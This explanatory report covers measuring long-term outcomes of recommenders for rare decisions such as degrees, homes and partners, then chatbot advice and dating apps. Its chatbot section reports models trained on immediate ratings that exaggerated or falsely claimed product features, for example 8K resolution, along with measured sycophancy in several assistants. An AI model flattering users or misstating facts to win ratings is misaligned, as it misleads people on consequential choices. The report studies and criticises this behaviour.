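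Netflix reviewed 200 of its past experiments, and according to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) gives more informative figures. Of the changes that the surrogate index favoured, 79% also passed on the two-month result, and the index favoured 65% of all the changes that passed. Together these figures imply that only about one change in ten passed on the two-month result, so never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

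The workshop participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself. But they named infrequent, one-time events, such as travel bookings, as an exception. Buying a home is a more extreme case, since most users in a two-week experiment won't buy one.

### When the surrogate becomes the target

So far the degree recommender has used first-year exams only to compare rankings. Suppose its engineers now train the ranker to maximise the pass rate. It can do that most easily by recommending courses with an easy first year. The pass rate climbs to 90%, and the index predicts a graduation rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%. But students who pass an easy first year often fail the second. If only 65% of them graduate, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 62.5%, below the 64% the operator started with.

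The older data correctly showed that passing predicted graduation, but this held only as long as nobody was choosing courses for their pass rates. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clicks on an advertisement that doesn't interest anyone in the product do not. One of the experts in *Evaluating for the Long Term* described a similar problem. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure just by sending a notification every seven days.

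Several surrogates are harder to game than one. Adding second-year enrolment to the index would show when good first-year results only reflect an easy first year, although it would take longer. A stronger protection is to leave at least one good surrogate out of the training objective and use it only for checking. The operator should also refit the prediction model as late outcomes come in, and distrust it after any major change to the ranker, because Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates work well only for experiments of the kind that produced them.

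### Learning while the results come in

An operator that ranks by a late outcome can update its estimate of that outcome every day as partial results arrive, rather than measuring on a single early date. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed such a method in *Impatient Bandits* to find new podcasts on Spotify that listeners would keep returning to. They counted the days on which a listener came back to a show during the 59 days after first hearing it.

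Their model starts from what happened with earlier shows: the average pattern of returns, how much shows differ, and how closely early returns go with later ones. It then adjusts the forecast for a new show as its listeners come back or don't. With a single early sign, the adjustment is

$$\text{forecast} = \mu_r + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r,s)}{\mathrm{var}(s)+v/n}\,(\bar s-\mu_s),$$

where $r$ is the late outcome, $s$ the early sign, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ their averages over past items, $\bar s$ the early result for the new item, $v$ the variation between people and $n$ the number of people observed.

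A job site could use the same formula for a new employer. Suppose that employers keep an average of 90% of their recruits for three months and 60% for two years. Suppose also that these rates have standard deviations of 5 and 10 points across employers, and a correlation of 0.7. At the new employer, 85% stay for three months. If that figure comes from thousands of recruits, the two-year forecast falls from 60% to 53%. If it comes from 17 out of 20, chance could easily explain the difference from the average, and the forecast falls only to 57.5%.

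Each day, the algorithm draws a random value for every show from the range still plausible under the model, then recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows that might turn out well therefore keep getting some listeners, while the algorithm soon stops sending listeners to shows that almost certainly won't.

In Spotify's data, the first 8 days of data on each show could explain half of the differences between shows in long-run appeal, and the first month could explain 95%. In simulations, an algorithm that ranked shows by whether listeners returned the day after discovering them did well for about a month and then stopped improving. An algorithm that waited for complete results had almost no information to learn from for the first 60 days.

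A longer paper, also titled *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), adds a trial on Spotify. The existing system gave new shows a standard score for long-run appeal until it had 60 days of data. The new system used the partial data, but ranked shows by its best current estimate, without the random draws. Under the new system, each appearance of a recently released show on a listener's screen led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7%, although people discovered slightly fewer new ones.

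The outcome of a degree takes much longer to measure than the sixty days used for podcasts. The method depends on complete records of earlier items, and when Zhang and colleagues ran it without them in a simulation, it did about as badly as waiting for the full outcome. An operator that wants to forecast five-year outcomes must therefore have already collected five-year outcomes for earlier items, and the relationship between early and late signs must not have changed since. The method also learns about an item from the many people who try it, which suits employers, courses and pension funds. A house or a partner is matched with only one household or person, so the operator could learn only about types, such as flats in a given building.

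### Whether the person decided well

Outcomes are also hard to use in medicine, because a patient can do badly after a sensible choice of treatment or well after a careless one, and nobody sees what would have happened with a different choice. Researchers therefore often assess the decision itself. The trial protocol *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* describes an informed choice as one based on the best current evidence that also reflects the values of the person making it.

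Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their benefits and harms and help people work out what matters most to them. A good recommender of degrees or pensions would do something close to this. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. Their paper is the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence. It compares decision aids with usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing.

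| Measure | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| People with an accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many | 25 |
| People whose choice was in line with their informed values | 1.75 times as many | 21 |
| People who left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
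| Regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower (−3.1 to 0.6), not significant | 22 |

If 30 in 100 people chose in line with their values under usual care, a 1.75-fold increase with decision aids would raise that to 52 or 53. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in the 1.75 figure because few of the trials measured whether choices matched values, but the evidence on knowledge and risk is stronger.

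Decisions that are better by this standard may not improve people's lives. Jordan (2024) points out in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?* that none of the trials measured whether people got the health outcomes they cared about. The result on regret is also ambiguous. Stacey and colleagues treat regret as a possible harm of decision aids, so they find the lack of an increase reassuring. But for an operator whose target is later endorsement, it is discouraging that people knew so much more and regretted their choices about as much as before.

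An operator can still adapt the method with little effort. Before a user commits, it can ask her a few questions with known answers, such as what a fund will charge her each year or how many students drop out of a course. It can also check her choice against her priorities. Suppose a user looking for a flat weights rent at 50%, commuting time at 30% and space at 20%. Flat X scores 8, 4 and 6 out of 10, and flat Y scores 6, 9 and 7. The weighted totals are 6.4 for X and 7.1 for Y, so if she picks X, either she has overlooked something or her stated weights are wrong, and the operator should ask her which.

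Exercises like this have a modest effect. *Clarifying Values*, a review of 33 articles on trials of such methods, finds that they reduced the share of choices at odds with people's values by 4 percentage points. Scoring options against explicit weights did better than the other methods. Part of that advantage comes from how the methods were tested, since an exercise that calculates which option fits a person's weights will do well on a test of whether her choice fits her values.

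The main advantage of decision quality is that the operator can measure it for nearly every user before they leave. But the operator should ask users about their priorities before showing them any options. Otherwise it can raise its score by persuading them to value what it has in stock. Users can also only be as well informed as the available facts allow.

### Surveys, panels and holdout groups

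*Long-Term User Value* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) recommends that platforms serve what users want on reflection. It treats the preferences users state directly, through settings and controls, as the most reliable evidence of what that is. Only a fraction of users use these, so platforms can also survey people and predict the answers of those they didn't survey, or have small groups deliberate at length and apply their conclusions to everyone. Outside researchers can then survey users about regret to check whether the platform is doing what it intended.

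The proposals cover recommenders in general, and some fit rare decisions better than others. Settings record what a first-time buyer believes she wants, which helps with ranking but isn't evidence of how she will feel later. Predicting the missing survey answers extends the survey's bias to everyone. In the example of rankers A and B, a model trained on the replies would learn to imitate B.

Outside surveys are more promising than they may seem. A university or regulator can sample from everyone who bought a home in a given year, including people who left every portal long ago, so it doesn't depend on the operator's contact list. Timing matters too. Some dating apps ask about a date soon after it happens, which catches people before they disappear but says little about year two. (An AI model can also simulate the consequences of a choice for the user to rate, if one trusts the simulation.)

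A panel can help decide what to count as success, which no data will settle, though it can't discover how options turn out. Twenty users of a degree recommender, for example, could spend a weekend deciding how much weight to give earnings, enjoyment of the course and the values that graduates come to hold.

To learn what a ranking does over years, an operator needs an experiment that lasts for years. It can use a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an old version or go without a feature that everyone else gets. Sigerson and colleagues describe a holdout at Facebook that removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula. After a month, users without these signals were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy"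 videos lower. Viewing fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

The experts at the workshop consider such reversals rare. But the exceptions they listed include changes to the quality and relevance of what people see, and a better ranking of homes or courses is one such change. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable because they show whether to trust a surrogate.

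Rare decisions make long experiments easier in one respect. A home buyer sees the ranking only until she buys, so the operator can randomise the rankings for a few months, then give everyone whichever looks better so far and wait for the long-term results. A social network has to keep its holdout group on the old version for as long as the experiment runs, while the new version keeps changing.

A follow-up study has to track people instead of accounts, so researchers must either ask for permission and contact details at the start or link to public records such as graduation lists. The study needs answers from about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 60% to 65%. If 20% of people reply, researchers have to enroll 7,500 in each group and pursue a sample of those who don't answer.

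### How predictable is the outcome?

Better measurement helps a ranker only if something about the outcome is predictable when the person chooses. Research on couples is discouraging on this point. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) used machine learning to try to predict who would desire whom at a speed-dating event. Single people filled in more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences beforehand, then each met everyone of the opposite sex for four minutes.

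Such desire has three parts: how much a person tends to like everybody, how much everybody tends to like that person, and how much one person likes another beyond both of these tendencies. The model explained 4–18% of the differences in how much people liked others, and 7–27% of the differences in how much others liked them. It explained none of the particular liking between two people, which is what a matchmaking service claims to predict. Attraction over four minutes is very different from a marriage, and the model was given questionnaires, not photographs or messages. Still, many dating services collect this questionnaire information.

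Existing couples are easier to assess. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick et al., 2020) pooled 43 studies that followed couples over time. People's answers about their relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed and how appreciated they felt, explained up to 45% of the differences in relationship quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Answers about themselves, such as their general satisfaction with life, explained up to 21% and 12%, and added nothing once the model had the answers about the relationship. The models largely could not predict whether a relationship would get better or worse.

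An 18% share of variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.42. Of two couples picked at random, the one with the better forecast turns out better about 64% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. A dating service that wants an early measurement should therefore ask new couples about their relationship a few months in. It should expect little from adding questions to the profile form.

Low predictability limits what a ranker can achieve more than it limits what an operator can measure. With 1,500 answers in each group, a rise from 60% to 65% in satisfied couples would probably be detectable even if nobody could have predicted which couples would be happy. But a weak surrogate can make the operator overconfident. Predictions that capture 18% of the variation in an outcome vary much less than the outcome itself, so a surrogate index built from them would have a margin of error less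 than half as wide as that of the real results. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this precision is valid only if the assumptions behind the index hold.

Most operators will need a quick measure to guide the ranking and a slow one to check it. A pension service could measure decision quality now and keep a holdout for a follow-up in ten years. A dating service could survey new couples after three months and again after three years.

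| Substitute | Decisions it suits | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Jobs and degrees, where someone already has long records of earlier users | Months | The new ranking breaks the link between the early sign and the outcome |
| Partial early signals | Options that many people take, such as employers, courses and funds | Weeks or months, once complete records exist | Old patterns no longer hold, or too few people take each option |
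| Decision quality | Pensions, insurance and degrees, where the main facts are known in advance | Minutes or days | The person decides well by her own standards and is unhappy later |
| Later survey | Partners and homes, where only the person knows how it went | Months or years | The people who reply differ from those who don't |
| Holdout with follow-up | Any of these, on a large service that is changing its objective | Years | The operator loses track of people, or the market has changed by the time it knows |
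| Deliberation panel | Degrees, careers and partners, where people disagree about what counts as success | Weeks | The panel doesn't resemble the users, or hasn't lived with the results |

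## Assistants that recommend in conversation

Many people now ask a chatbot about a big decision before, or instead of, visiting a listing site. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 6% of these the user asked what to do in their own life. Of the conversations seeking such guidance, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The questions ranged from small ones, such as how to talk to a crush, to whether to take a job or move halfway across the world.

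Unlike a listing site, a chatbot has no fixed catalogue. Its makers train it largely on people's opinions of its answers, and usually not on clicks.

### Why ratings reward optimism

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict these choices, then tune the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Evaluators can check the answer to a sum, but to judge advice about a degree they have to predict how the degree would turn out, partly from the answers they have just read.

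Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the value she expects at that moment the foresight value, and contrast it with a hindsight value. In simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,z).$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as whether the course suits her, and $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is how well she does if $s$ is true and she acts on $z$. The chatbot's answers can change the probabilities $b$, which are her own beliefs, but not the probabilities $P$, which come from a separate model without access to the conversation.

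Suppose a user asks an assistant about a course that has a 30% chance of suiting her. Enrolling is worth 1 if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't, and not enrolling is worth 0. If the assistant answers accurately, she doesn't enrol and expects 0. If it exaggerates and makes her 90% sure that the course will suit her, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she gives the chat a high rating and enrols. Her true expected result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A rating at the end of the chat therefore rewards the exaggerated answer, even though that answer leaves her worse off on average.

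This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scored well, and a student learns how her degree turned out too late to correct her rating.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues propose using hindsight feedback, in which evaluators rate advice after seeing its consequences. Real consequences could take years to appear, so a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice.

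They tested the method in three settings: shopping for products such as televisions, choosing a restaurant, and choosing an online course. The user always had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full table of features, but the user had to ask about them. The table left some features unspecified, so the only honest answer to some questions was that the information wasn't available.

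The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the evaluator and the outcomes in the main experiments. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

They measured true utility by what the user bought, if anything. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the user's requirement scores −1. Buying something that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the user pays $1,500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.67.

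Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings for shopping brought the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated users must therefore have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it. Training on simulated hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model did its own simulating. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate ratings also raised those ratings and lowered true utility.

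The effects also spread beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 on a question-answering test for made-up facts before the shopping training, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.52 after training on hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for a shopping study. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, and saw answers generated beforehand by one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again at the end. Between the two ratings, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. The regret rate was based on these choices.

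| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the result was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An operator comparing the two versions by immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, even though people who used the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

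### From televisions to careers

These results show that the problem is real and that a remedy exists for simple purchases. It is much less certain how well the remedy would work for decisions about a career or a marriage. The models were far weaker than the ones people consult today, and stronger models might exaggerate less or do so more convincingly. The stakes were also low, since the purchases were imaginary and even the most expensive data science courses in the simulations cost about $2,000. The study with human participants covered only shopping.

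The tasks were also unusually easy to judge, because each user had a clear requirement and the simulator could look up whether the product met it. A student choosing a degree may not know what she requires, and a recommender can't look up how her career will go.

Distant consequences matter much more for her as well. Liang and colleagues prove that the part of the future left out of the simulation can change a comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

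$$\frac{\gamma^{n} R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $n$ is the number of periods simulated, $R$ is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one period, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. If a period is a year and $\gamma = 0.95$, simulating ten years leaves out up to 60% of the largest possible difference ($0.95^{10}$), and simulating thirty leaves out up to 21%. A television shows its resolution on the first day.

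Liang and colleagues defend imperfect simulators by pointing out that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading her. But if the simulator overestimates how many engineering students graduate, training will still push the chatbot to recommend engineering too often, even if it says nothing false about any particular course. Developers would have to check the simulator against real outcomes, or at least against surrogates that predict them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

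### Flattery in personal advice

In 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The updated model agreed with users too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company said its changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

Researchers call excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the user in 51% of them. (Reddit votes are an imperfect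 standard, and Cheng and colleagues note that they probably reflect American norms.)

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got flattery rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Quality ratings and the wish to return therefore both favoured the chatbot that gave worse advice. The study measured only intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so it doesn't show that flattery ends friendships.

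Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships. A chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel, and users argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued back and 9% of those where they didn't.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that reproduced this pressure. In difficult test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Another Claude model graded the responses, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. But the result suggests that flattery depends partly on what developers train for.

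Some users will choose a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked to choose, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Letting users pick their adviser's style therefore won't reliably get them better advice.

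### What happens to people who take the advice

Bad advice from chatbots would matter less if people ignored it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether people follow such advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. A control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

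Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Among personal problems, career advice had the lowest rate, at 65%. Software rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and people followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

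The advice did not detectably improve well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the second survey the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was also true among those given advice about hobbies, so the difference may only reflect which people tend to act on suggestions.

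The finding that people follow the advice is more useful than the null result on well-being, even though it relies on their own reports. The null result is weak evidence about rare decisions, because someone whom the chatbot persuaded to retrain as a nurse would probably not even have applied after three weeks. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, and a filter removed the few potentially harmful answers before participants saw them.

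Longer studies have found that chatbots can make people feel better for a while without lasting benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it and more inclined to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), even though they spent as much time with other people.

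In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. They adjusted a model's internal workings so that it did more or less to befriend the user. People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The friendly versions also lifted people's mood, but by less as the weeks went by, and a month of use produced no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

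Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers train on overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot later. This is a reason for anyone setting an objective to be wary of ratings in general. First impressions lost most of their predictive value within a month, and nobody in the trial had yet lived with the result of a major decision.

Advice from chatbots may also affect whom people ask next. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants became more willing to accept its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice; the exception was the group whose chatbot used a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Every group used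 a chatbot, so repeated questions about advice may have caused some of the change.

Chatbots designed for well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with access to an app called Flourish had small improvements in positive mood, loneliness and sense of belonging. But supporting a student's mood is a different task from helping her choose a degree.

### What developers say they optimise for

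In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also said that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. OpenAI promised new behaviour for such high-stakes personal decisions and better measures of long-term usefulness. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions.

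Withholding a verdict is sensible when the chatbot has heard one side of a story and the choice depends on the user's values. For other decisions, a plain recommendation is better than a balanced list of pros and cons, such as when two pension funds track the same index and one charges three times as much. A chatbot can also influence a choice without giving a verdict, through which questions it asks and which drawbacks it mentions first, and the same training objective shapes those too.

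OpenAI also says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This measure creates a less perverse incentive for a general assistant than for a dating app. Suppose someone has 40 conversations a month with a chatbot, two of them about finding a flat. When she finds one, the chatbot's developer loses 5% of her use, while a property portal loses all her use of its site, so the developer has little reason to prolong her search. But her return is almost no evidence of whether the flat was a good choice, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people keener to return.

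An assistant's incentives depend largely on who pays for it, as with any recommender. OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with users', because people who get real help will keep paying. But users can't quickly tell whether career advice is good, and in the meantime they may prefer a chatbot that praises their plans.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly since OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. By the end of August it was bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which lists advertising alongside subscriptions, business products and developer fees. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had used it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that there were 20,000 advertisers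 in late August.

In a section called "Where decisions take shape", OpenAI's August announcement gives looking for a job as one reason people come to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the advertising system uses a language model to work out what a user wants from several turns of conversation, then auctions the ad space. Even if advertisers have no influence over the answers, a user who has just described her worries about money and her wish to retrain may see a paid option next to the advice. Advertisers can probably also earn more from a student choosing a university than from someone checking their grammar, which would make conversations about big decisions unusually valuable to the developer.

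Referral fees would create a stronger temptation, for example if universities paid a degree recommender for each enrolment. Anyone judging an assistant should ask whether the company receives such payments, and whether the people who train the model can see how much each answer earns.

### When an assistant can do better than a list

The strongest reason to use an assistant for a rare decision is that it can ask what the person wants before showing her any options. A property portal starts with a price and a number of bedrooms, but an assistant can find out that she wants to move because she hates her commute. It can then suggest changing jobs or staying put, which no portal lists. It can also compare houses across every portal, or compare the cost of a degree with three years of earnings, without owning any of the options.

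One of the main recommendations in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* is to question the user's framing. Its author wrote ideal advice for several imagined high-stakes situations and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The recommendation reflects one person's judgement, but training on immediate ratings would tend to discourage this kind of questioning, since people seldom enjoy being told they have asked the wrong question.

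Many people also have no good adviser. Some of Claude's users said they came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that leading models gave better one-off advice on well-being than crowdsourced human advisers. It also warns that people may stop asking one another for advice, and recommends that chatbots encourage users to talk to someone where appropriate.

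An assistant that does well on tests doesn't necessarily help people make good decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a large study in which members of the public used language models to help with medical decisions. The models did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them did no better than people who relied on traditional methods. Developers should therefore test what users decide after talking to the assistant, as well as what the assistant answers by itself.

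An assistant will also cause congestion if millions of applicants with similar grades ask it where to apply and it names the same five courses each time. A job board can cap how often it shows each vacancy, but an assistant that treats every conversation separately has no count of how many other people have just received the same suggestion.

An assistant's developer has an advantage over the operator of a dating app or a property portal, whose satisfied users leave. Someone who used a chatbot to choose a degree will probably still be using it in her second year, for essays or recipes, so the developer can ask her how the choice turned out. Anthropic says its transcripts don't show what people did after getting guidance, and it proposes follow-up interviews to find out. Its sample included about 9,800 guidance conversations about careers. If one in ten of those users agreed to answer a few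 questions a year later, the company would have nearly a thousand real outcomes to check a simulator against. This would miss people who had stopped using Claude, so the company would still need to trace some of them another way.

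## Judging a running system: the record of dating apps

Chatbots have advised people on big decisions for only a few years, but dating sites have existed since the mid-1990s. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) note in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* that by 2013 dating sites had overtaken friends as the most common way for American couples to meet. Researchers, regulators and courts have all examined them, so dating is a good case for working through an audit. An auditor needs to know what the operator says it optimises, what it measures, how it makes money, and what happens to users.

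### What the companies say they do

Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, says its business depends on "successful outcomes", not on how much people use its apps, according to Michigan Public's *The dating app paradox*. In the Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026), the company describes Tinder's main purpose as helping people make meaningful connections and encouraging those who meet online to meet in person. Hinge advertises itself as the app "designed to be deleted".

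These are statements of purpose, and a ranker needs a number to maximise. The companies have published only outlines of how they rank people. Tinder said in 2019 that it had stopped relying on an "Elo score", a single rating of each user's desirability, and that it prioritised people who were nearby and active on the app. Favouring active people makes a reply more likely, but it also rewards users for opening the app often. Tinder did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

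Hinge said in 2018 that its "Most Compatible" suggestions used the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Everyone on one side of the market proposes to their favourite person on the other side. Each person who receives proposals keeps the best one so far and rejects the rest, and those rejected propose to their next choice. When the proposals stop, the matching is stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners.

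A stable matching is not necessarily the best one. Suppose Ann rates Bob 9 and Carl 8, while Dora rates Bob 8 and Carl 1. If both men slightly prefer Ann, the only stable matching pairs Ann with Bob and Dora with Carl. Swapping the men would lower Ann's rating of her match by 1 and raise Dora's by 7. The algorithm also needs each person's preferences as input, and Hinge has to predict those from behaviour on the app, so the inversion problem remains.

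Hinge collects one measurement that most recommenders lack. Its "We Met" survey asks people who have exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would like to see the person again. A good first date is much closer to what users want than a like or a message, but it is only a surrogate for a good relationship. Hinge doesn't appear to have published how well one predicts the other, or how many people answer the survey.

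Users have few ways to check any of this themselves. European law entitles them to see the data a company holds about them, but in November 2026 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Match's Irish subsidiary €11 million over Tinder's responses to such requests (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*, 2026). According to Smalley's *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations* (2026), Tinder's download tool left out some kinds of data without telling users and only summarized others. Tinder is contesting the fine in court. Even a complete download would show a user only her own records, and she would need other people's to find out whether the app had passed over someone better for her.

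### What they earn from

Most dating apps are free to use and charge for extras, such as being more visible or messaging people who haven't shown interest. About a third of Americans who have used a dating app have paid for one, and Michigan Public cites an estimate that those who pay spend $18 to $19 a month. At Grindr, a service for gay users, fewer than 10% of users subscribe, but subscribers bring in more than 80% of revenue, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). The company therefore loses far more revenue when a subscriber finds a partner and leaves than when an average user does.

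In Gieselmann's model of deliberate delay, a platform has less reason to prolong a search if it can charge each user what a good match is worth to them. Tinder has tried to tailor its prices, but this has led to legal trouble:

- It agreed to pay $60.5 million to about 268,000 Californians whom it had charged more because of their age, according to Levine (2026), in *Tinder $60.5M Age Discrimination Class Action Settlement*.
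- It used software to find users who showed little interest in paying full price and offered them discounts. After European consumer authorities objected, it agreed to tell users when software had set their discount (The Star's *Tinder to provide EU users with more clarity on prices* (2024)).

There are good reasons to object to both practices. But if fairness rules push an app towards charging everyone the same monthly price, its revenue will depend more on how many months people stay.

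Other cases concern what the companies promise. Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action by a user who says Match.com advertises "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they require a further payment. If that is true, the company sells its better recommendations separately. In 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC says Match must stop misrepresenting its guarantees, stop locking people out of accounts they have paid for, and make cancelling easier.

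Consumer protection cases have so far dealt with prices, promises, cancellation and access to data. None has examined whether the ranking itself serves users.

### Couples who met online

The simplest way to judge the results is to ask couples how they met and how happy they are. Ershov and colleagues cite three such surveys, which disagree. Cacioppo and others (2013) found that marriages that began online were happier and less likely to end, but the dating service eHarmony funded their survey, so the result calls for some caution. Potarca (2020) found no difference in relationship quality among couples in Switzerland. Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall (2024) found that people who had met online were less satisfied with their marriages.

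The surveys cover different years, countries and kinds of service, and people who date online differ from people who don't. The surveys also leave out everyone who is still single. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two services. On the first, 50 find a partner and 45 of them are happy, while on the second, 400 find a partner and 320 of them are happy. The first service would look better in a survey of couples, by 90% to 80%, although about seven times as many people found a partner and were happy on the second.

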